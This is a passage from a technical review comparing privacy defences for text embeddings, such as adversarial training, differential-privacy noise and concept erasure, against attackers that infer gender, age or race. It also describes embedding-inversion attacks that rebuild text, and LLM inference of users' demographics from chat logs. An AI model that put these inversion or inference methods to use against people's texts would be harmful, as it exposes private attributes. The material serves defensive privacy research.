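Plant and colleagues tested five defences on English, French, German, Danish and Norwegian reviews. They used seven encoders for English and three or four for each of the other languages. The stated ε was 0.1 for local noise and for CAPE, and 20 for word replacement under metric differential privacy. A co-trained attacker predicted gender, country or age. The table gives the attacker's F1 on BERT embeddings of the English reviews, and the last column gives the F1 for predicting the rating, averaged over encoders.

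| Defence | Gender | Country | Age | Rating (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.746 | 0.714 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.375 | 0.649 | 0.448 | 0.705 |
| Metric noise | 0.653 | 0.798 | 0.498 | 0.648 |
| Local noise | 0.375 | 0.649 | 0.449 | 0.600 |
| CAPE | 0.507 | 0.649 | 0.339 | 0.493 |
| Cross-gradient training | 0.375 | 0.649 | 0.449 | 0.491 |
| Constant predictor | 0.375 | 0.649 | 0.449 | – |

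At face value, gradient reversal looks clearly best. It brings the attacker's performance as low as local noise does, but the rating F1 falls by 0.009 instead of 0.114. Plant and colleagues, however, preferred CAPE because it reduced the attacker's F1 by about 30% on average, compared with 19% for local noise and 6% for metric noise.

In these averages, an attacker that fails to train counts as protection. Under gradient reversal, the scores for all seven English encoders were within 0.003 of 0.375, 0.649 and 0.449, and cross-gradient training gave exactly those scores every time. A predictor that always gives the same answer would get these scores, which suggests that the attackers ignored their input. Plant and colleagues noticed the uniformity and suggested a less likely explanation, that the methods suppress stylistic cues and so make the embeddings more alike.

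The other languages show the same pattern. Under cross-gradient training, all four French encoders scored 0.404, 0.985 and 0.419, and all four German encoders scored 0.528, 0.985 and 0.328. The Danish encoders also share a single set of scores, as do the Norwegian ones. Scores from working attackers would not match to three decimals across encoders as different as GloVe and RoBERTa.

CAPE's lead over local noise has a similar cause. The attacker predicting age from CAPE's embeddings scored 0.339 on BERT and 0.278 on multilingual BERT, both below the constant predictor's 0.449. As in the experiment on attacker size, an attacker can score below the constant predictor by favouring a rarer class.

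Local noise made ratings so hard to predict from GloVe and Komninos vectors that Plant and colleagues reported no results for those encoders. The attacker results for local noise and CAPE therefore cover only the five stronger encoders. Cross-gradient training and CAPE have nearly the same average rating F1 in English and the same average in Norwegian (0.424). Both methods probably left the main classifier predicting the most common rating.

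### An undefended baseline that cannot be right

Metric noise appears to have made the author's country easier to predict. The attacker's F1 rose from 0.749 to 0.798 on BERT and by 0.025 to 0.073 on the other six English encoders. Replacing words at random cannot add information about where the author lives, because the new text depends on the author only through the original text. So either the attackers on undefended embeddings missed much of that information, or their scores measure something other than how much of it the embeddings contain.

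The gender scores suggest a mix-up. With two classes, the F1 of each class is 2T/(2T + e), where T is the share of all reviews that are in the class and labeled correctly, and e is the share of all reviews labeled incorrectly. The gender attacker on undefended GloVe embeddings had an accuracy of 0.749, so e = 0.251. The weighted F1 is lowest when every error falls on the same gender.

- If all the errors fall on the rarer gender, T is 0.537 for the commoner gender and 0.463 − 0.251 = 0.212 for the rarer one. The F1 scores are 0.811 and 0.628, and their weighted average is 0.726.
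- If all the errors fall on the commoner gender, the weighted average is 0.737.

The published F1 of 0.674 is too low for any gender classifier with that accuracy on these reviews. All seven encoders have a published F1 below the minimum possible for their accuracy. For BERT, the minimum is 0.774 and the published value is 0.737. Averaging accuracy and F1 over several runs could produce this mismatch, but some of the BERT runs would have had to identify gender correctly at least 90% of the time.

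The undefended attacker scores look more like scores for predicting the rating. For each encoder, the three attributes have almost the same F1, although a constant predictor would score very differently on each. On a mixed set of reviews in all five languages, the nine undefended attacker scores average 0.615, which is also the F1 Plant and colleagues report for the rating. A mislabelled baseline would also explain why local noise seemed to raise the country score on multilingual BERT from 0.598 to 0.860 in that set. In English the match is only approximate (0.722 against 0.714), so the explanation is still a guess there.

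The gender leak in English is therefore probably smaller than the 25 points that the BERT scores imply, and the 26.5-point figure calculated earlier for RoBERTa has the same flaw. The experiment on attacker size gives a better estimate. Its F1 scores on undefended BERT, 0.646 to 0.685, correspond to accuracies between about 65% and 72%, or 11 to 18 points above the constant predictor.

Against that range, metric noise did almost nothing to hide gender, since its attacker on BERT scored 0.653. The other four languages, which have plausible baselines, show the same result. Averaged over encoders, the gender attacker's F1 went from 0.677 to 0.642 in French, from 0.647 to 0.656 in German, from 0.632 to 0.625 in Danish and from 0.600 to 0.596 in Norwegian. The rating F1 changed by at most 0.011. At ε = 20 the mechanism returns most words unchanged, which explains why it has little effect on either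 rating prediction or the gender attacker.

The uncertain baseline also weakens Plant and colleagues' claim, kept in the abstract of their 2025 journal version, that defences work better on larger models. The preprint based this claim on average reductions in attacker performance of 25% for ALBERT (11 million parameters), 30% for BERT (109 million), 32% for GPT-2 (117 million) and 39% for RoBERTa (125 million). Under local noise, however, the gender attackers on BERT and RoBERTa fell to 0.375, while those on ALBERT and GPT-2 still worked, scoring 0.646 and 0.561. The order of the encoders may mostly reflect which attackers failed to train.

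### Tweets and biographies

Maheshwari and colleagues compared FEDERATE, which combines corrected noise with an adversary, against corrected noise alone and an adversary alone. For tweets, they put two trainable layers on fixed vectors from DeepMoji, a 2017 network trained to predict emojis. For 393,423 online biographies, they put three trainable layers on fixed BERT vectors. The main tasks were to predict a tweet's sentiment and which of 28 occupations a biography's subject had.

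After training, they fitted a new two-layer attacker to embeddings of the validation texts and scored it on the test texts. The table gives percentages averaged over five random seeds. Where noise was added, the privacy budget ε is between 8 and 20.

| Training | Tweets: sentiment | Tweets: race attacker | Biographies: occupation | Biographies: gender attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.1 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 75.9 |
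| One adversary | 75.2 | 88.1 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| Three orthogonal adversaries | 75.3 | 88.0 | 79.3 | 68.2 |
| Repeated linear projection (INLP) | 67.6 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| Noise | 71.5 | 66.3 | 77.9 | 62.2 |
| Noise and one adversary | 75.2 | 61.7 | 77.8 | 56.9 |

On tweets, where guessing scores 50%, adversarial training made the race attacker slightly more accurate. It did better on biographies, removing about a third of the gender leak if always guessing the same gender scores about 56%, as Simai and colleagues found on their version of these data. Noise alone removed more than half of the race leak on tweets and about two thirds of the gender leak on biographies.

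Combining adversarial training with noise gives the least accurate attacker in both columns, but the evidence that it beats noise alone is stronger for biographies than for race. The race attacker's accuracy has a spread of 3.6 points with noise alone and 5.1 points with the combination. If these are standard deviations over the five seeds, the 4.6-point difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. On biographies the spread is only one point for each method, so the 5.3-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

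The methods rank differently on tweets by description length, which measures how hard the attribute is to extract. INLP has the longest description (24.8, against 22.9 for the combination and 21.1 for noise), although an attacker still predicts the attribute correctly 80.3% of the time. The attribute is hard to extract from INLP's embeddings with few labelled examples but easy with many, so an eavesdropper with a large labelled collection would do well.

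Maheshwari and colleagues saw no significant change in the attacker's accuracy when they varied the adversarial weight λ from 0.1 to about 3. This suggests that they did not handicap the adversary by choosing its settings for fairness rather than privacy.

### Reviews, news and blogs

Lyu and colleagues compared DPNR, their noise scheme, with the adversarial training of Coavoux and colleagues. They fine-tuned BERT on the main task, using 22,142 American Trustpilot reviews, 11,657 news articles and 7,098 blog posts for training. They then trained the attacker, a two-layer network with 512 units, on the finished model's embeddings. For reviews and blogs, the table shows the attacker's accuracy, averaged over age and gender. For news, it shows the attacker's F1 for whether an article names each of five people. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs. DPNR's stated ε is 0.05.

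| Data and measure | Constant predictor | No defence | Adversary | Noise (DPNR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: rating accuracy | 79.4 | 85.5 | 85.3 | 85.7 |
| Reviews: attacker accuracy | 63.6 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 61.6 |
| News: topic accuracy | 57.8 | 78.8 | 57.0 | 80.9 |
| News: attacker F1 | 50.7 | 76.8 | 50.3 | 45.6 |
| Blogs: topic accuracy | 34.2 | 97.1 | 94.6 | 96.7 |
| Blogs: attacker accuracy | 53.0 | 66.1 | 65.0 | 50.3 |

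On blogs, adversarial training removed 1.2 of the 13.1 points of leakage and lowered topic accuracy by 2.4 points. Coavoux and colleagues had removed 3.4 of 9.0 points on blogs with an LSTM, so their method transferred poorly to BERT. On reviews, leakage without a defense was only 1.7 points, which left little for either method to remove.

On news, adversarial training only partly hid the names, and it lowered topic accuracy below that of a constant predictor, so the embedding was no longer useful for predicting topic. One of the five people appears in 18% of the articles. Without a defence, the attacker caught 82.0% of the articles naming this person and raised a false alarm on 3.3% of the rest. After adversarial training, it still caught 39.7%, with false alarms on 1.4%. With noise, it did no better than guessing, catching 8.5% with false alarms on 9.1%.

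The earlier doubts about DPNR's accuracy figures and the weak attackers used to test it make the size of its lead uncertain. These doubts don't affect the adversarial results, which involve no noise and agree with Elazar and Goldberg's findings.

### Why the order flips

The studies differ in several ways at once. The table sets out those that could matter, with ε corrected for the sensitivity error.

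| | Trustpilot in five languages | Tweets and biographies | Reviews, news and blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker behind the scores | Co-trained | Fresh | Fresh |
| What trains before the noise | Little or nothing | Two or three layers on fixed vectors | All of BERT |
| Budget for local noise, corrected | 76.8 | 8 to 20 | 38.4 |
| Commonest class of the private attribute | 54% to 76% | 50% for race, about 56% for gender | 64% on reviews, 53% on blogs |
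| Apparent winner | Gradient reversal | Noise, with or without an adversary | Noise |

Gradient reversal looked so good on Trustpilot because of the type of attacker used to test it. Results on Trustpilot reviews had already conflicted in the same way in 2018. Li and colleagues reported large reductions in leakage using attackers trained alongside the encoder, while Coavoux and colleagues reported small reductions using newly trained attackers. Elazar and Goldberg then found the same gap between the two kinds of attacker on a single encoder.

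On BERT and RoBERTa, attackers trained alongside the encoder score the same as a constant predictor against both gradient reversal and local noise. Gradient reversal ranks higher because its rating F1 is better. A new attacker trained on the finished embeddings would break the tie, because the noise remains in the vector after training, whereas gradient reversal leaves only the changes the encoder made in response to the co-trained attacker.

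Training the encoder more thoroughly does not make gradient reversal reliable. Han and colleagues called for a test in which the pretrained encoder itself trains against the attacker. The adversarial baseline of Lyu and colleagues comes closest to that test, and it barely changed the leak on blogs. Measured with newly trained attackers, gradient reversal has removed anywhere from none of a demographic leak, for race in tweets encoded by DeepMoji, to 59% of it, for race in the tweets that Elazar and Goldberg encoded with an LSTM. The result for gender in the biographies falls between these, although the BERT vectors there were fixed. Whether the encoder trains does not predict where a result falls in this range.

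Training the encoder matters much more for noise than for adversarial training. On Trustpilot, the noise was added to the pretrained vector before any layer trained for the task. Suppose that good and bad reviews differ by 0.05 (an invented figure) in each of 768 coordinates scaled between 0 and 1. With noise of scale 10, as in the preprint, even the best classifier would be right only 52.8% of the time. An encoder trained to withstand the noise could put good reviews at 1 and bad reviews at 0 in every coordinate, and a classifier would then be right about 91% of the time. This difference probably explains most of the accuracy lost to local noise on Trustpilot. DPNR used the same mechanism with twice as much noise and lost no accuracy on the rating, though its accuracy figures are partly in doubt.

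The privacy budget alone cannot explain the reversal. The corrected ε is several times looser on Trustpilot than on tweets and biographies, yet noise did more damage on Trustpilot. Within one set-up, though, the budget matters a great deal. When Maheshwari and colleagues lowered ε from 16 to 8 for noise alone, occupation accuracy on the biographies fell from 77.8% to 64.8%, while the gender attacker's accuracy fell only from 60.3% to 56.0%. Sentiment accuracy on tweets barely changed (71.7% to 71.3%), because choosing between two labels takes much less information than choosing among 28. A team that tested only biographies at ε = 8 could reasonably have concluded that noise reduces accuracy too much.

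Skewed classes affect the size of the reported numbers more than their order, because they set the constant predictor's score. A link between the attribute and the main task makes gradient reversal harder, because it encourages the encoder to keep the attribute. Maheshwari and colleagues trained on tweets in which race and sentiment were linked, but that can't be the whole reason gradient reversal failed in their experiment. Elazar and Goldberg trained on similarly skewed tweets, and one adversary still removed more than half of the race leak.

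The results therefore reversed for two separate reasons. Gradient reversal did well on Trustpilot because of the attackers used to evaluate it, while noise did badly there mainly because it was added to vectors that could not adapt to it.

### Newer comparisons

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat this comparison of adversarial training and differential-privacy noise on a current embedding model with newly trained attackers. El Zein and Henderson compare their noise with other kinds of noise, as do Tsai and colleagues. For adversarial training, the most useful recent evidence comes from research on concept erasure, where newly trained attackers are standard.

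*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* covers Adversarial Scrubbing, a 2021 method that fine-tunes the whole language model against an attacker, and FaRM, which instead fine-tunes the model to spread out the embeddings within each group. After either method, new nonlinear classifiers could still recover part of the protected attribute, so the weakness that Elazar and Goldberg found in a small LSTM persists when a much larger model is trained against an attacker.

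Erasing gender information from embeddings after training can reduce a newly trained gender classifier to near-chance accuracy on the biographies while preserving most of the information about occupation. Simai and colleagues report the following percentages for their own method and Obliviator at similar levels of gender accuracy.

| Embeddings | Gender attacker | Occupation, Simai's method | Occupation, Obliviator |
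|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | about 56 | about 74 | 56 to 61 |
| GPT-2 | about 58 | about 70 | 56 to 65 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57 | 76.3 | 50 to 70 |

FEDERATE's 2022 result, 56.9% for the gender attacker and 77.8% for occupation, is close to the best of these. The comparison is loose because the encoders, attackers and data splits differ, and FEDERATE trains its layers on the occupation labels. Still, it suggests that combining noise with an adversary was already competitive with the best erasers of 2026 on this dataset, and that neither approach has to lose much occupation performance to hide gender.

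Race in tweets is harder to hide with erasure too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports that its method performed comparably to competing methods there but did not beat them, and that strong erasure often means neutralising a large part of the embedding. On the biographies, FaRM and a related method called KRaM hid gender better as measured by description length, but lowered occupation accuracy substantially. The ranking of the methods can therefore still depend on the measure, as it did for INLP and noise on tweets.

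Freshly trained attackers may also be too weak to test how well noise protects embeddings. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) studies attackers that rebuild text from noisy embeddings. The standard attack, Vec2Text, guesses a text, embeds the guess and corrects it by comparing the two embeddings. When the attacker trains on noisy vectors, the two embeddings carry separate noise, so their difference contains twice as much. Training on noisy vectors improved reconstruction from GTR-base embeddings by only five to eight points over an attacker trained on clean ones. An attack that removes much of the noise before correcting the guess raised the F1 for recovered words from 0.581 to 0.772.

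That experiment measured recovered text, not gender or age, but the tests on tweets, biographies, reviews and blogs share the same limitation. Their attackers learned directly from the noisy vectors, with no separate step to remove the noise. With a privacy budget of 8 or more, the formal bound is too loose to rule out a better attack, so an eavesdropper could achieve at least the 56.9% and 61.7% accuracies measured for the combined scheme.

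## Costs that attacker accuracy does not show

The studies compared above tested attributes that someone had chosen and labelled in advance. Adversarial training requires those labels, while adding noise requires them only for testing.

### Labels, and attributes nobody labelled

Adversarial training needs texts labelled with every attribute it is meant to hide, because the co-trained attacker learns from those labels. Song and Shmatikov (2019) write in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* that every known censoring method requires such a "blacklist" of attributes. Hiding several attributes at once, as Li and colleagues did, takes an attacker and a set of labels for each. Such labels are scarce. Only 7% of the British Trustpilot users had an age on record, and Plant and colleagues warn that comparable datasets are rare, especially for less-studied languages. The model's owner must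 also collect and store the demographic data that the defence is meant to hide.

Coavoux and colleagues tried an adversary that needs only the texts, with no demographic labels. It is a language model that learns to rebuild the text, character by character, from the embedding, while the encoder trains to make this harder. This training also pushes the encoder to discard anything that helps to rebuild the text, including words the main task relies on.

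The three-attribute experiment by Li and colleagues gives a rough idea of how adversarial training affects attributes it does not target. Training against the age attacker alone lowered the country leak from 33.4 points to 21.0 and the sex leak from 4.6 to 3.3. Training against the country attacker alone left the sex leak almost unchanged at 4.5. Training against one attribute therefore gave others some protection, but not reliably, and none of these scores came from a fresh attacker.

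An embedding can evidently reveal an attribute that did not vary in the encoder's training data. Song and Shmatikov trained classifiers to recognise gender from photographs of faces, using people of a single race each time. An adversary could not have learned to detect race from any of these training sets, because every photograph in a set had the same race label. Song and Shmatikov then ran the classifiers' encoders on photographs of four races and trained a new attacker on the embeddings. It identified race with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, compared with 62.2% when the encoder had trained on all the races and 42.5% for always guessing the same race.

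Noise schemes without an adversary never use attribute labels, so measuring what leaks after noise alone always tests an unseen attribute. Maheshwari and colleagues' race attack on tweets is one example. Plant and colleagues proposed a scheme in 2022 that combines noise with an adversary, but no one seems to have tested such a scheme on an attribute its adversary was not trained on.

Differential-privacy noise fully removes the need for demographic labels only when ε is small. At the values of ε where text classifiers still work, the formal bound rules out almost no leakage, and the evidence that noise hides race or gender comes from attackers trained on labelled examples. An untested attribute could be encoded in one of the strong coordinates that survive the noise.

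### When the attribute predicts the label

The invented review example above showed that hiding gender forces errors when women and men give five stars at different rates. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general result. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of two groups that truly have the positive label. If the embedding carries no information about the group, every classifier that reads it satisfies

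error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

The argument is the same as in the example. If the classifier predicts the positive label at rate r in both groups, its error rates in the two groups are at least |p₀ − r| and |p₁ − r|. By the triangle inequality, these add up to at least |p₀ − p₁|.

The data come from the 1994 US census, where 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned at least $50,000. At those rates, 1,000 men and 1,000 women would include 310 male and 113 female high earners. The table shows the fewest errors a classifier can make if it must label the same number of men and women as high earners.

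| High earners predicted in each group | Errors among men | Errors among women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 197 | 0 | 197 |
| 212 | 98 | 99 | 197 |
| 310 | 0 | 197 | 197 |

The total never falls below 197, but the theorem does not determine how the errors are divided between men and women. Men make up 67.3% of the census records, so a classifier tuned for overall accuracy would do best by predicting 31.0% for both groups. It could then misclassify as few as 6.4% of all people, all of them women.

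If the embeddings still carry some information about the group, the bound loosens to |p₀ − p₁| − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two groups' embeddings (0 when their distributions are identical, 1 when they never overlap). With groups of equal size, the best possible attacker is right with probability ½ + d/2. The bound therefore no longer forces any errors once this attacker beats chance by half the difference in base rates, which is 9.9 points in the census example. An attacker who knew only a person's true income label would beat chance by the same amount.

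Zhao and Gordon also trained a network on these records against a gender attacker. With an adversarial weight of 5, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners fell from 18.9 points to 3.2, while the overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. The errors that the theorem requires can overlap with those the undefended network already made. Raising the weight to 50 narrowed the gap by another 0.4 points and raised the error to 20.1%. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) proves a lower bound specifically for hiding attributes, and reports that adversarial training often gave the best balance between hiding and accuracy.

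The bound depends on the population that uses the system. Maheshwari and colleagues trained on tweets that were 80% positive in African-American English and 20% positive in Standard American English. On texts with that mix, a classifier using embeddings with no trace of race would be wrong at least 30% of the time. Their test tweets were evenly balanced, so the bound is zero for them, and adversarial training raised accuracy on that test set.

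The main task and the private attribute are much more closely linked in Song and Shmatikov's Twitter data. The main task was to predict an author's age, and the private attribute was which of 151 users had written the tweet. Each user has one age, so any embedding that predicts age also narrows down the user. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on age from 76.2% to 58.0%, compared with 45.2% for a constant predictor, but it lowered a newly trained attacker's accuracy at identifying the author only from 38.5% to 34.3%. On Yelp reviews, where the main task was to predict the rating, accuracy on that task fell by one point and the attacker's accuracy fell from 33.1% to 27.3%.

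Even that protection was weaker than it appeared. Song and Shmatikov had the attacker train an undefended encoder on labelled texts, learn a transformation from the defended embeddings to the undefended ones, and attack the transformed embeddings. This reversed about half of the reduction in attacker accuracy on Twitter and 70% of it on Yelp.

The theorem also applies to noise, but noise usually reduces accuracy more for a different reason. A budget of ε keeps d at or below (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), so the census bound makes errors unavoidable only when ε is below 0.40. At that budget, no classifier can exceed 59.9% accuracy on any evenly balanced two-way label, even one unrelated to gender. Adversarial training has no unavoidable accuracy loss when attribute and label are unrelated, whereas the loss from noise depends on how much information the main task needs.

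### Fairer decisions from leaking embeddings

Many teams use adversarial training to make decisions fairer. A common measure of fairness is the true-positive-rate gap, which is the difference between two groups in how often the classifier correctly identifies positive examples. The table gives the gaps that Maheshwari and colleagues measured, in percentage points averaged over five runs. The biographies column gives the root mean square of the gaps for 28 occupations.

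| Training | Tweets (race) | Biographies (gender) | Face attributes (gender) | Census records (gender) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.3 | 15.9 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| Repeated linear projection (INLP) | 9.2 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 3.9 |
| Noise | 21.2 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| One adversary | 5.0 | 13.1 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Three orthogonal adversaries | 2.1 | 13.4 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Noise and one adversary | 1.8 | 11.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

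On tweets, a single adversary removed four fifths of the gap, but a fresh attacker still predicted race from the embeddings as easily as before. On the face data, the gap shrank from 12.3 points to 7.8, while the gender attacker's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.0%. Noise on tweets removed more than half of the race leak but left most of the gap.

An embedding that leaks demographics can still produce fair decisions, because the gap between groups depends only on what the main classifier uses, while an eavesdropper can use everything in the embedding. Adding noise does not change which information the classifier relies on. Race helped predict sentiment in the training tweets, so training encouraged the encoder to keep some racial information where the noise does the least damage. A small gap is therefore not evidence of low leakage, or the reverse.

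The size of the gap also depends on how a team picks its settings. On tweets, the most accurate combined model had a gap of 5.5 points. The 1.8 in the table is for the fairest model within one point of the best validation accuracy, and allowing three points reduced the gap to 0.9. Choosing a model this way requires race labels for the validation tweets, so a team that selects for fairness loses the advantage noise has over adversarial training, which is that it doesn't need those labels.

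Maheshwari and colleagues also cite research in which differential privacy made decisions less fair. The systems in that research add noise during training to protect the people in the training set, whereas FEDERATE adds it to the embeddings of new texts, so the earlier findings do not apply directly.

### Rebuilding the text

An eavesdropper who can reconstruct a text from its embedding learns whatever the text states, including attributes the defender did not think to hide. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* tested this kind of reconstruction in November 2026 with the vec2text attack. The table gives the percentage of 800 texts, each 60 to 80 characters long, that the attack recovered word for word from undefended embeddings, ignoring capitalization. The last column gives the time needed to train the attack on five GPUs.

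| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General prompts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open weights) | 14.8 | 11.1 | 32 hours |
| mistral-embed | 31.6 | 18.5 | 61 hours |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4 | 24.5 | 62 hours |

The health prompts were questions to a chatbot. Many had stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to recover. The results on them are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on clinical notes or full-length reviews. The study did not measure how often the attack recovered a name, an age or any other single fact.

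Newer attacks need less preparation, according to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026). ALGEN (2025) trains its text generator on public data and needs only a few leaked vectors to align the victim's embeddings with its own. Zero2Text (2026) needs no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, only the ability to query the victim's encoder. It scores candidate sentences from a language model with a linear map from the embedding space of the attacker's own model to the victim's, and updates the map as it runs. Every attack in the survey needs either access to the encoder or leaked pairs. Keeping the encoder secret would therefore help, but computing embeddings on users' devices puts a copy of the encoder on every device.

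Gradient reversal against a gender attacker does not train the encoder to hide the rest of the text. Maheshwari and colleagues left the reconstruction of text from embeddings for future work, even for their scheme that combines adversarial training with noise. Noise has a better record against reconstruction, and Tsai and colleagues designed SPARSE to defend against it.

### Inferring attributes from the text itself

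Embedding defences help only if the text stays private. Trustpilot reviews are public, and a language model can infer a good deal about their authors from the text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a message about traffic near the "Industrial Area" roundabout, the price of karak (a spiced tea) and watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. The place name suggests Doha, and the school memory suggests an age of about 28 to 33.

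In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each user's age bracket, gender and country. They removed messages in which users described themselves, then asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to infer the three attributes from the rest. Its weighted F1 was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, well above the constant predictor. Most of the signal for country and gender was in the first 5% of a history. Unlike the attackers in the embedding studies, the model needed no labelled examples, only a prompt.

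The model's errors followed stereotypes, such as associating technical topics with men and fluent English with Americans. As a result, it classified half of the women as men, assigned about half of the Pakistani users to the wrong country, and correctly identified no one aged 45 or over. People who fit the stereotypes lose their privacy, while others are given a false profile, and an average score hides the difference between these harms.

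Protection against this attack has to start before the author shares the text. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, combine two steps. The first asks a language model to guess an attribute and explain its reasoning, then rewrites the words that revealed the attribute. The second appends a short string of characters, found by trial and error, that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer. Together they cut open models' accuracy at inferring attributes from about 50% to below 5%.

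Finding the string requires the model's word probabilities, so only the rewriting can be used against closed models. The string also removes nothing from the text, so an attacker who deleted it, or who used an ordinary classifier instead of a chat model, would presumably get past it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the work often falls to users, since developers cannot weaken a model's reasoning without making it less useful.

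### Who has to act, and what it costs

| Defence | Who applies it | Labels for training | Work when a new attribute needs hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | Model owner | Main task and attribute | Retrain the encoder and embed stored texts again |
| Laplace noise with trained layers | Model owner trains the layers, user's device adds the noise | Main task | None for the formal guarantee, a new test at loose budgets |
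| Word replacement | User's device | None | The same |
| Concept erasure after training | Whoever holds the embeddings | Attribute | Fit another eraser |

With gradient reversal, users have to trust that the model's owner did the training and tested it properly. They can add noise themselves, but it damages the main task far more if the encoder wasn't trained with it, so they still need the owner's cooperation to limit the damage. Companies that buy embeddings from a provider such as OpenAI have to send it the raw text and cannot retrain the encoder. They can only add noise to the stored vectors, erase a concept from them or train extra layers on top.

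Organisations often reuse one embedding for several tasks, such as search, sorting and recommendation. Any number of classifiers can read the same noisy vector without further privacy loss, whereas the privacy budgets add up if each task receives a separate noisy vector. But layers trained to preserve the rating through the noise are not trained to preserve the topic or anything else a later task might need.

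Erasure has a similar problem, which He and colleagues measured on photographs of faces. They tried 85 combinations of a main task and an erased attribute with four encoders. After erasure with LEACE, accuracy dropped mainly on comparisons between people from different groups, and mainly for linear classifiers. Someone who publishes erased embeddings cannot know which later tasks will depend on such comparisons. The privacy gain was small, because between 91.5% and 97.3% of the leakage beyond what the main-task label reveals survived the erasure.

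Training the small layers that Maheshwari and colleagues used took only about 30 minutes per run on an ordinary processor. Most of the computing time goes into searching for good settings. Combining adversarial training with noise means tuning both λ and ε. Trying fifteen values of λ with ten of ε takes 150 runs, or 75 hours for each random seed, compared with 7.5 hours for tuning λ alone. Fine-tuning a whole encoder against an attacker would multiply these times.

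Adding Laplace noise to a finished embedding takes one random draw per coordinate. Word replacement takes much more computation, because the device must compare every noisy word vector with the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 400,000 words and 300 numbers per word, that is 120 million multiplications for each word of the text. Plant and colleagues found that the search took too much computation to run during training, so they computed all the replacements beforehand.
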